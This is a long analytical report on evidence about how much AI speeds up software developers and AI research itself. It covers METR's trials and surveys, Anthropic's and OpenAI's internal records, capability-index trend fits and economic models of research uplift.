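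Both kinds of selection make AI look less useful than it is, so METR considers its estimates a likely lower bound. It adds that selection seems to affect only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the error. Some developers also failed to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none. If they gave up on the slowest tasks, that also makes the measured benefit smaller than the real one.

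Other problems could bias the result in either direction. A developer may start an agent on one task and work on another while it runs. If she counts the overlapping time toward both tasks, AI looks slower than it is, and if she leaves out some of her time supervising the agent, it looks faster. Some participants also said the quality of their finished work differed between the two conditions. The time saved understates AI's benefit if AI leads people to write more tests and documentation, and overstates it if their code gets sloppier.

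METR's *Progress Report* (2026) makes a stronger claim than the detailed results, describing recent models as causing "material acceleration". The intervals alone don't support that wording, which depends on the interviews and on the argument that the missing tasks would have shown bigger gains. That argument is plausible but doesn't quantify the gains.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the data and estimated a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save substantial time. The largest estimated speed-up for any one developer was 25%. These figures are far below the several-fold gains that some people report, although the tasks with the largest gains may be the ones that developers withheld from the experiment.

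### Other ways to run the experiment

METR has proposed six alternative approaches, each with a drawback. It could run shorter, more intensive trials at higher pay, since people may tolerate a few days without AI better than several months. It could also give everyone the same fixed tasks, as in the Copilot trial, so that nobody could withhold tasks, but these would be less like real work.

METR could also assign each developer to use AI for all of their tasks or for none. Developers would then have less reason to withhold particular tasks, but even more people might refuse to join. The results would also be noisier, because some developers are much faster than others, whereas the existing design compares tasks done by the same person.

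The remaining options are questionnaires, records of how people use AI, and tests of agents working alone. None of them requires anyone to give up AI, but they lose the main advantage of random assignment, which separates the effect of AI from people's choices about when to use it.

### Faster at which tasks?

Even a perfect measurement of time can mislead, because people change what they work on when some tasks start to take less time. In a May note, METR (2026) describes an engineer who spends half of an eight-hour day writing four documents and the other half making four changes to a program. AI then doubles her speed at the changes but doesn't help with the documents. She still splits her day equally, so she now produces four documents and eight changes.

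Her uplift depends on the question:

- Her old day's work would now take six hours instead of eight, an uplift of 8 ÷ 6, or 1.33.
- Her new day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI, an uplift of 12 ÷ 8, or 1.5.
- The value of her work has risen by a factor somewhere between those two, depending on how useful the four extra changes are. If value is the square root of documents × changes, it rises from 4 to 5.66, an uplift of 1.41.

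The three answers diverge as AI improves more at some tasks than at others. In METR's second example, AI makes program changes five times faster, and the answers become 1.67 for the old work, 3 for the new work and 2.24 for value. METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for a task that people do only because AI has made it quick, and that adds much less value than the time saved would imply. Some minor fixes probably fit this description. Anthropic found that 8.6% of the tasks its own staff did with its coding agent, Claude Code, were small repairs that people would normally have put off.

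The order of the three measures depends on people spending their time well and knowing how much AI helps with each task. The 2025 trial gives reason to doubt that they know this. A developer who keeps using AI where it slows her down could have a lower uplift on her new tasks than on her old ones.

Estimates based on records of people's work with coding agents have the same problem as the 12-hour figure. METR (2026) used such records in February to estimate that seven of its technical staff completed AI-assisted tasks between 1.5 and 13 times faster. It treats this as a soft upper limit on their true uplift.

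### What 349 technical workers reported

The value of people's work matters most for predicting AI progress. To try to measure it, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 129 academics and PhD students. METR asked them how long it would have taken them to produce equally valuable work without AI, and how many copies of themselves, all without AI, their team would need to replace them.

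The median respondent reported that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.4 to 2, depending on the question, and their speed by 3. METR had expected a gap between value and speed and was surprised that it wasn't larger. In its example, a researcher spends four hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a website that would have taken 120 hours by hand. Her week's output would have taken 156 hours without AI, a speed-up of 3.9, but the value of her work rises much less if hardly anyone needs the website.

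Asked about three dates in the same wording, respondents put their value uplift at 1.3 in March 2025 and 2 in March 2026, and predicted 2.5 for March 2027. They gave the 2025 figure from memory, and METR's own trial around that time had found a slowdown.

Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may have been unusually interested in AI. METR's own staff reported the lowest gains of any group. Knowing about the 2025 trial may have made them more realistic or led them to overcorrect, or AI may have been less useful for their work.

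METR also looked closely at the seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could examine the published work of two of them, and was confident both had overstated their gains. A third seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of useful work, but METR suspected the gain was more in quantity than in value.

As another check, METR asked people what they would give up to keep AI. The median answer was 29% of a month's salary, which seems roughly compatible with a large gain in value. METR considers this weak evidence because employees don't receive most of the value of their extra output, and because Claude estimated the salaries from people's employers and locations.

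### What Anthropic's staff reported

Anthropic publishes a system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, with each major model. Several of these include estimates of uplift from its own staff:

| Model | Who answered | Reported uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 18 people, mostly heavy users of Claude Code | Median 2, mean 3.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 16 people in a wider range of roles | Median 2, mean 2.5 |
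| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | About 130 people, in a poll on the messaging service Slack | Geometric mean about 4 |

The figures don't form a reliable trend. The median didn't change between the first two models, but this could hide a real improvement, because Anthropic had stopped concentrating on heavy users, who probably report larger gains. With so few people, a few enthusiasts can also raise the mean a lot. Estimates for Opus 4.6 ranged from 1.3 to 8.

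The choice between median and mean can affect a safety decision. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic had decided that a median uplift below 3 would count as evidence that the model couldn't automate the work of a junior researcher. The median of 2 met that condition, but the mean of 3.2 would not have. Anthropic also required that fewer than half of the participants think the model could do the whole job, and none did. It later relied on the survey of 16 staff in its February 2026 risk report.

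Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects that the Mythos card doesn't define uplift or give the survey question. A fourfold gain could mean that AI is as useful as having every employee work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking, or as useful as having four times as many employees, which is worth much less because people have to coordinate. It could also mean that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI, in which case the figure includes any Cadillac tasks.

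On the first definition, Redwood Research guesses that the true figure was about 1.55, though it calls this estimate imprecise. It thinks a real fourfold gain would mean full automation of AI research was much closer than it had thought. Anthropic's follow-up checks also give some reason for caution. In the first weeks of using Mythos Preview, staff made several claims that it had independently delivered a major research contribution. When Anthropic investigated, it found that the contributions were real but smaller or different from what people had first thought, and that in some cases the model had reliably carried out a person's plan.

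### Why self-reports run high, and why nobody can simply correct them

People asked how much AI speeds them up have to imagine a month without it, and the easiest way is to think of the tasks where it helped most. They may forget the meetings and decisions that take as long as ever. Some of the developers METR studied also said that working with AI took less effort, and a less tiring hour can seem shorter. Staff at an AI company are also judging a product they helped make and want to succeed.

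It is tempting to correct for all this with the 2025 trial, where the developers overestimated the time AI saved by 39 percentage points (from a believed saving of 20% to an actual loss of 19%). But the same data support more than one correction. Expressed as uplift, the developers believed in a factor of 1.25 and actually had 0.84, so their true uplift was 0.67 times what they believed. The two methods give quite different answers for later surveys:

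| Self-reported uplift | Multiplied by 0.67 | With 39 points taken off the time saved |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 2.7 | 1.6 |

Neither correction is obviously right. According to METR, the 2025 trial is the only study that has measured both perceived and actual gains in the same people on the same scale, so both corrections depend on 16 developers and a slowdown that could have been from 2% to 39%. The developers were working on familiar code with older tools, and fewer than half had used Cursor before. People who have since spent months with coding agents may judge the effect of these tools better. The surveys also used different questions, and correcting for misjudged task times won't remove the error from counting work that nobody needed.

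For future surveys at AI companies, METR recommends asking about value instead of speed, and asking managers or productivity researchers about the staff as a whole. Redwood Research would prefer to survey employees who understand the different definitions of uplift, even if they aren't typical, and to have an outside organisation run the survey. Both approaches should produce more careful answers, but neither provides a measured result to check those answers against.

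### Novices in a biology laboratory

Software suits AI unusually well because a developer can copy its answer straight into a program and run it. Laboratory work also requires skilled hands and an eye for when something looks wrong. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of its kind, which tested whether AI could help beginners with the kind of work involved in building a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial was prompted by the concern that AI could give untrained people the skills to make a biological weapon, but it used a virus that doesn't cause disease.

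The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One had only the internet, while the other also had the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without their usual safety filters. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, everyone had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to use. Staff who didn't know which group a sample came from assessed the results.

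Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Chance could easily explain that difference. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding compared with 55.3%, and reached that goal about six days sooner. It was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked.

So few people finished that the main result is weak evidence about how much AI helps. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. After seeing the data, they therefore combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is more likely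 than none, and a very large one is unlikely for these models and users.

Part of the difficulty was getting good answers from the AI. The models often suggested the wrong genetic sequences and materials, errors a beginner can't recognise, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to a model. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because it is easier to learn a physical technique by watching someone do it. By the eighth week, the AI group thought AI was less helpful than it had in the second, while the group without AI had become more convinced that it would have helped them. METR's developers had stayed optimistic about AI, which may be because lost time is easier to overlook than dead cells.

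The trial doesn't measure the worst case for biological risk, because someone with more skill at using AI, more time or a newer model might do considerably better. But participants also didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the steps into one project, all of which would make the real task harder.

Experts may also benefit more than novices, because they can spot wrong answers. To test Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave 20 people with PhDs in molecular biology up to 20 hours to write plans for novel biological work. Those with AI scored about twice as high as those with only the internet, although the graders didn't consider any plan both highly creative and likely to work. The participants didn't have to carry out their plans, so the trial couldn't reveal the practical problems that stopped most of the novices.

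Trials like these are slow and expensive, and developers don't repeat them for every model. In July 2026 Anthropic assessed the biological risks of Claude Opus 5 with automated tests alone, because it judged that the model didn't go beyond the abilities of Claude Mythos 5. The company acknowledged that such tests may miss what happens when people use a model in a real research setting.

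## What AI developers' internal records show

AI developers' own systems already log how long agents run, what staff ask them to do and how well each new model performs. These records don't depend on volunteers, unlike trials and surveys, which rely on a few dozen or a few hundred people who agree to take part. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI published two sets of such records and Anthropic let METR examine some of its own, but outsiders still see only what the companies choose to release.

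### Inputs, activity and outputs

A company's records cover its research inputs (agent hours and spending), its researchers' activities (writing code and running experiments) and the resulting improvements in its models. Of these, only the model improvements can show that research progress is accelerating.

Inputs and activity can grow enormously without models improving any faster. If a company's researchers run three times as many experiments as last year but the extra ones mostly test weak ideas, its next model may be no bigger an improvement than usual.

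OpenAI groups its records differently. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), which it published in November, lists lines of code and experiments as outputs, next to a score for the company's models. Code is an output of engineering, but coding is only part of the job, as Kwa (2026) points out. Anthropic's staff merge eight times as much code as they used to without doing eight times as much research.

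The big advantage of records of inputs and activity is that they arrive every day, whereas a company finishes only a handful of major models a year. A surge in agent use could therefore be a sign of faster progress months before that progress was visible in any model.

### Three agent workdays for every human one

OpenAI published its first account, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, on September 6, 2026. It reports that by mid-August, agents in the company's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total running time had been less than the humans' working time. An agent running nonstop completes three eight-hour workdays a day, so 3.1 is roughly one such agent for each person at work. The figure doesn't measure how much the agents got done, since a slower agent would run for more hours to do the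 same work.

Spending has similar problems. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of agent time a day, at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, and a tenth of researchers were using more than $7,000. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the heaviest users had reached $23,000 by November. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noticed that the median had stayed around $150 from June into July and then quadrupled by late August. He guesses that staff had just got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, the jump reflects a new and possibly more expensive model more than a gradual change in how people work.

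In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached its highest level since the company began tracking it in January 2025. Use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, became wider as the number rose, but the company's supply of compute also grew a lot, and more compute allows more experiments with or without agents.

Some of the more persuasive evidence is indirect. OpenAI's researchers were posting fewer questions in one of the main internal channels for technical help, and the company knew of no other human-run channel where those questions had moved. Attendance fell at several teams' office hours for troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding them. Nobody earns credit for asking fewer questions, so this measure is harder to inflate than a count of lines of code, but it covers only one bottleneck.

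OpenAI also used Epoch AI's list of AI R&D tasks to sort its agents' tokens. Every category grew between January and August, especially technical help and monitoring training runs, while high-level planning remained a tiny share. This is consistent with people still making the important decisions, but planning would use a small share of tokens either way, because a researcher can record a decision to drop a project in one line, while the project's code may run to thousands.

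### The "research intern"

In the same report, OpenAI said that it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern" by September 2026. It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

OpenAI cites its own measurements but doesn't state what success rate the goal required. In its records from the previous six months, someone had stepped in at least once in more than half of the cases where agents succeeded at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. A human intern needs help too, so this doesn't contradict OpenAI's claim. In the terms used for Epoch AI's rating scale, though, the AI intern provides heavy assistance rather than automation.

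### Success rates on real research tasks

In November OpenAI published estimates of how often agents finish a job with no human help, a measure closer to automation. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

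The type of task mattered at least as much as its length. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. These estimates count only work that agents completed unaided, so some of the other 75%, which Udinmwen's article describes as failures, may have been completed with human help.

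Nobody timed a person doing these tasks. For the similar figures in its September report, OpenAI grouped tasks by the estimated time a person would need. It then had an AI agent (an "agentic classifier") examine the record of each session and judge whether the work had succeeded. OpenAI left out sessions with uncertain outcomes.

Each step can introduce errors. Estimates of task length are as rough here as in METR's suite, so many tasks in a two-to-four-hour group may belong in another. Leaving out uncertain outcomes could make agents look better than they are, because the clearest outcomes probably come from tasks that a computer can check, and agents do best at those. For example, if 600 of 1,000 tasks had a clear outcome and agents succeeded at 276 of those, the published rate would be 46%. If agents succeeded at only 80 of the other 400, the true rate would be about 36%.

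### When staff change what they delegate

Errors like these might stay the same from month to month, which would leave the trend intact. A more serious problem for the trend is that researchers change which tasks they choose to hand over to AI.

Suppose that in March researchers give agents 100 monitoring tasks and 100 inference-coding tasks, and the agents succeed at 79% and 25% of them, respectively. The overall success rate is 52%. By October the researchers have learned that agents are good at monitoring, so they delegate 300 monitoring tasks and the same 100 coding tasks. The overall rate rises to 65.5%, although the agents haven't improved. OpenAI did see a notable increase in monitoring work.

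The distortion can also go in the opposite direction. As researchers come to trust agents, they give them vaguer and harder tasks. OpenAI reports that its staff have been delegating longer and more high-level work. Sorting tasks by length removes some of this effect, but a two-hour job with unclear instructions is still harder than one with a precise specification.

People's habits also affect whether a success counts as unaided. A researcher watching one agent may correct it at the first sign of trouble, even if it would have recovered by itself. When she runs four agents, she leaves each one alone for longer, so more of their successes count as unaided. OpenAI's staff were increasingly running several agents at once.

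Statisticians measure inflation by pricing the same basket of goods every month, so that a change in what people buy doesn't look like a change in prices. OpenAI could likewise calculate each month's success rate with March's mix of tasks, or give every new model the same set of old research tasks. But even a perfect measure of how well agents do their work wouldn't show how fast OpenAI's models are improving.

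### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside estimate of how fast a company's models are improving. A METR team equal to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied records of benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly for data analysis.

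*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR saw the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models and the date each became available to most employees. METR did not ask to try the models and had no access to them. The dates matter because a model can help with research inside the company long before the public hears of it, and some models are never released.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

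### Turning hundreds of benchmarks into one score

The main public evidence for this conclusion is a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Averaging benchmark results wouldn't work, because no benchmark covers every model, and older benchmarks are much easier than newer ones. The ECI instead places models and benchmarks on a single scale, much as Nguyen and Fithian did with models and METR's tasks:

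expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* sets how sharply scores rise as models improve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A computer searches for the values that best match all the known results.

According to the explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic's version of the index, the AECI, covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic combined its results with Epoch AI's public data, but the two sets overlap too little to compare a model's AECI directly with its public ECI.

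To look for acceleration, an analyst plots each model's score against its date and fits two straight lines that meet at a chosen date. The acceleration is the slope of the later line divided by the slope of the earlier one. METR put the break at October 2025 and got 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The later line rises by about 29 points a year, so the earlier one must have risen by about 15.

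### How firm is the bend?

The result can depend heavily on where the analyst puts the break. Anthropic made a similar calculation in April 2026, just after finishing Claude Mythos Preview. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.9. With the break at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.3, because the later line then depended almost entirely on one very strong model.

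By October METR had access to more recent models, including unreleased ones. These help determine whether Anthropic's progress sped up or jumped once, which can't be settled from public models alone. A company that trains a much larger model than usual may get a one-off gain and then continue at its old pace. A lasting speedup matters more, because the company then gets further ahead of the old trend every month.

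Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could support a single jump at Mythos. He argues that adding the internal models rules that out and raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the forum user dprkay redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits the data quite well. That would still be a substantial acceleration, but less than a doubling.

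A more systematic approach is to fit many kinds of curve and compare how well they describe the data. Epoch AI has compared seven, including a single straight line, separate lines for reasoning models and others, a line with one break, and several curves that steepen gradually. A more flexible curve always fits past data at least as well as a simpler version of itself, so Epoch AI uses a statistic that penalises extra flexibility to choose between a straight line and a broken one. With only a few models after the break, several curves can fit about equally well.

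METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 leaves out much of this uncertainty. As Brinsa notes, it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of models. The estimate also depends on assumptions about how difficulty is spread across tasks. Recent models have improved more than their scores suggest if the hardest tasks are further apart in difficulty than the index assumes, and less if they are closer together. Under METR's alternative assumptions, the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

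When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR's two possible explanations are that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, and that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. The first would weaken the case for a doubling, while the second would leave it mostly intact. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, so the newest models, which matter most here, are the hardest to score.

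### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

Even a definite bend in the trend wouldn't show what caused it. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. On the simplest reading, if progress is now twice as fast as before, it would be about 1.2 times as fast without AI.

METR is confident that training compute didn't start growing faster, which rules out one obvious alternative to AI as the cause of the speed-up. The interviews were less conclusive. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to code, and that they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the speed-up was due to AI.

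In informal Slack polls in October, staff estimated that the best internal model sped them up about 12-fold on average. METR treats this as very loose evidence. The polls don't contradict METR's twofold estimate, because uplift can be much larger than acceleration.

The blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread that began in 2024. Responding to METR, he points out that the industry's best ECI scores had already begun rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024. Most of that change came from OpenAI, which had started training models to reason step by step with large-scale reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful attempts. Coding agents were too weak at the time to have caused the change. Anthropic's models showed no such speedup until late 2025, and theirs was about the same size, so Anthropic may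 have got the same gain from reasoning a year later.

METR partly agrees, since it thinks factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also credits some of the recent progress to reinforcement learning. The dispute is about what has kept progress fast since then. The later line looks fairly straight, so for METR to be right, gains from other sources must have faded at roughly the same rate as AI's help grew. That could have happened, but the published scores don't show that it did.

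More time should help show which explanation is right. If Anthropic was catching up on one training method, its progress should stay at the new rate or slow down as the gains from that method run out. If AI is now responsible for the faster progress, progress should speed up again as the models get better at research, unless new ideas become harder to find at the same time.

Compute is also harder to rule out as a cause of the acceleration than METR's finding on training compute suggests, because companies also need compute for thousands of smaller experiments. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that a company has a strong reason to buy its researchers more compute when they become more productive. Allowing for this, he estimates that AI's share of the acceleration is below 50%. His estimate is based on Anthropic's incentives rather than records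 of its purchases. If Anthropic added the compute only because AI had made its researchers faster, AI was still an indirect cause of the acceleration that came from compute.

### The evidence Anthropic removed

METR may have good answers to some of these objections, but readers can't see them. Anthropic had the right to remove any information that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, some intermediate measures of progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), it also includes METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the current speed-up. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the full version.

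Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the details could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much". He also acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

The two main numbers deserve different levels of trust. METR published its chart of AECI scores, and outsiders such as dprkay have already tested other explanations against it. They can't do the same with the 80% figure, which depends on METR's judgment. Even seeing the evidence behind it might not settle the matter, since METR says that much of what Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very unsure how to interpret it.

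METR disclosed that one team member had discussed a job at Anthropic during this period and turned down an offer, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. It also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion on that question.

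### Twelve minutes or six hours?

OpenAI's success rates can also be compared with benchmark results. In his November essay, Naam estimated that the longest tasks agents complete 80% of the time are about 12 minutes long inside OpenAI and nine minutes long inside Google. Benchmark results for the same models would suggest 80% time horizons of more than six hours, which is 33 times as long as his estimate for OpenAI and 41 times as long as his estimate for Google.

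METR hadn't measured those six hours directly. Its older tasks were too easy for the newest models, so Naam relied on extrapolations that convert a model's ECI into a time horizon. The ECI may be the wrong basis for this, since a small error in the conversion becomes a large error in hours. METR did measure Claude Opus 4.6, which had an 80% horizon of a little over an hour, about six times OpenAI's internal figure. That probably understates the gap, because Opus 4.6 came out in February and OpenAI's staff were using much newer agents by October.

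Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies that published data. That could partly explain a larger gap in Naam's essay, between OpenAI's internal horizon and an estimate of 26.7 hours for the best models available on September 1. It can't explain the 33-fold gap, because Naam found that gap by comparing each company's internal results with benchmark estimates for its own models. Naam would like Anthropic to publish the same kind of data.

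The objection about impossible tasks is stronger. Benchmark designers remove tasks that nobody can complete, but researchers sometimes ask for things that can't work, such as an experiment on data the company doesn't have. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 1.2 hours on a benchmark. If 15% of real tasks are impossible regardless of length, its 50% horizon at work falls to 6.6 hours and its 80% horizon to seven minutes. If more than 20% are impossible, it has no 80% horizon. A modest number of impossible tasks could therefore explain a large part of Naam's gap, even if the agent is just as capable at work as on the benchmark.

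Real work also has a higher standard for success than automatic tests. When METR (2025) gave an agent 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, the agent's code very rarely passed manual review, according to METR's summer 2025 progress report. A researcher at OpenAI who has to rewrite an agent's code presumably wouldn't count the task as an unaided success.

The two kinds of horizon may also be based on different estimates of human time. METR's times come from newcomers, while estimates for internal tasks may assume someone who already knows the code. Ordinary errors in the human times are too small to explain the gap, since the largest error ErnestScribbler considered changed horizons only 2.3-fold. But comparing horizons as a ratio can exaggerate the difference in ability. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's 30-minute tasks were barely harder for AI than its two-minute ones. If OpenAI's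 tasks follow the same pattern, a small improvement could raise its agents' horizon from 12 minutes to 30.

Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted. The choice of 80% matters here too. METR's formula for time horizons can turn OpenAI's published success rates into a rough estimate, taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as typical lengths for the two groups of tasks:

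| Month | Success at 2–4 hours | Success at 4–8 hours | Implied 50% horizon | Implied 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 23% | 13% | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | 46% | 35% | 2 hours 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

In these figures, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's benchmark trend since 2023, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. The 80% estimates are especially rough because they extrapolate the curve to tasks far shorter than those used to fit it. Changes in what staff delegate could also have affected every number in the table. Still, the pattern suggests that OpenAI's agents have become much better at long tasks but not much more reliable on short ones.

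## From faster tasks to faster AI progress: the models and forecasts

Forecasters use economists' formulas for factory production to estimate how much AI progress speeds up when researchers finish some of their tasks faster. They treat research as output made from inputs such as code, ideas and computing power, and calculate how much that output rises when one input becomes much easier to get.

### Eight times as much code

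One such calculation starts from a figure in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. In the second quarter of 2026, the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The amount was flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026 as agents worked alone for longer. Anthropic doesn't reward staff for writing more lines, but it warns that the eightfold increase is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

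Suppose coding took up a share *β* of a researcher's time before AI. If research needs code and other work in fixed proportions, extra code is useless without more of the other work. Even if coding became instant, her uplift would be at most 1 ÷ (1 − *β*), as in Amdahl's law. With *β* at one third, that limit is 1.5, and she could use at most 1.5 times as much code. An eightfold rise in code therefore means that code can replace some of the other work, or that engineers are writing a lot of code they don't need.

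In July 2026, Kwa, a researcher at METR, published a model in which one kind of work can partly replace another. A researcher might run ten quick tests instead of spending an afternoon deciding which one to run. The model uses *σ* for how easily one kind of work replaces another. If AI lets her write *g* times as much code per hour, and she divides her time as well as possible, the ratio of code to other work rises by a factor of *g*^*σ*. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the model's assumptions and conclusion.

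Say she now does *q* times as much other work as before, and so *q* × *g*^*σ* times as much code. The other work fills (1 − *β*) × *q* of her day. The code fills *β* × *q* × *g*^*σ* ÷ *g*, because she writes it *g* times as fast. Together they have to fill exactly one day, which gives

*q* = 1 ÷ (*βg*^(*σ*−1) + 1 − *β*)

The model then combines the two quantities, each measured relative to its level before AI, into the value of her research:

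value = (*β* × code^((*σ*−1)/*σ*) + (1 − *β*) × other^((*σ*−1)/*σ*))^(*σ*/(*σ*−1))

Before AI, both quantities are 1 and so is the value. Putting in the new quantities gives her uplift, *U*, and the increase in her code, *M*:

*U* = (*βg*^(*σ*−1) + 1 − *β*)^(1/(*σ*−1))

*M* = *g*^*σ* ÷ *U*^(*σ*−1)

When *σ* is 1, the exponent in the formula for *U* involves division by zero. In the limit as *σ* approaches 1, *M* equals *g* and *U* equals *M*^*β*.

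Anthropic hasn't published *g*, but *M* is 8, and that is enough to find *U* for any choice of *β* and *σ*. With *β* at one third, the results are:

| Ease of substitution, *σ* | Coding speed-up, *g* | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift, *U* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 34 | 8% | 1.9 |
| 1 | 8 | 33% | 2.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 67% | 2.0 |

In the bottom row, *g* is 4, so *U* is 4/3 + 2/3 = 2 and *M* is 4² ÷ 2 = 8.

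The uplift barely changes because the same eightfold rise in code output can come about in different ways. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers move away from coding, so only an enormous speed-up could produce eight times as much code. If it is a good substitute, they spend most of their day coding, and a modest speed-up is enough. The agreement is nearly perfect only because *M* happens to be close to *e*², about 7.4, where Kwa shows that *σ* has almost no effect. If code output rose twentyfold, the same three values of *σ* would give uplifts of 2.1, 2.7 and 3.4.

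The share of time spent coding before AI, *β*, has a much bigger effect. With *σ* at 1, a *β* of 0.2 gives an uplift of 1.5 and a *β* of 0.5 gives 2.8. Kwa uses 0.5, roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable. The engineer in the opening example coded for three hours out of eight, which would give 2.2. Anthropic could narrow down *β* by publishing how its staff divided their time before AI, and comparing that with how they divide it now would also reveal *σ*.

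### When the extra code is worth less

All of these figures assume that an average line of code is worth as much as before. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. Kwa takes 1.83 as a rough central estimate. Dividing 8 by 1.83 leaves a 4.4-fold increase, which lowers the uplift for *β* = 1/3 and *σ* = 1 from 2 to 1.6. If half of the remaining code also added nothing, the uplift would fall to 1.3.

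Kwa doubts that wordiness inflates the figure by much more than a factor of two. Code output per person rose from 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025, when AI already wrote most of the code, to 5.8 times the old level in the next quarter. The newer models didn't seem much wordier than the older ones, so wordiness probably doesn't explain most of that jump.

It could have come from code that is concise but has little value. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that maps every dependency between a project's tasks, and code that redoes all of a project's statistics for a single sanity check. He argues that such code can't be completely worthless if people choose their tasks sensibly. METR's staff mostly get less than a 25-fold speed-up on it, so it must be worth at least 1/25 as much as the code they would otherwise have written by hand in the same number of hours. This minimum is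 low, and it doesn't hold if people write code because it has become fun.

Redwood Research's Ryan Greenblatt similarly guessed that having AI write 90% of a company's code would less than double its engineers' productivity. One reader objected that developers at a good company are still responsible for the quality of the code they merge. Reviewers can reject bad code, but they have less reason to reject a working tool that nobody needed.

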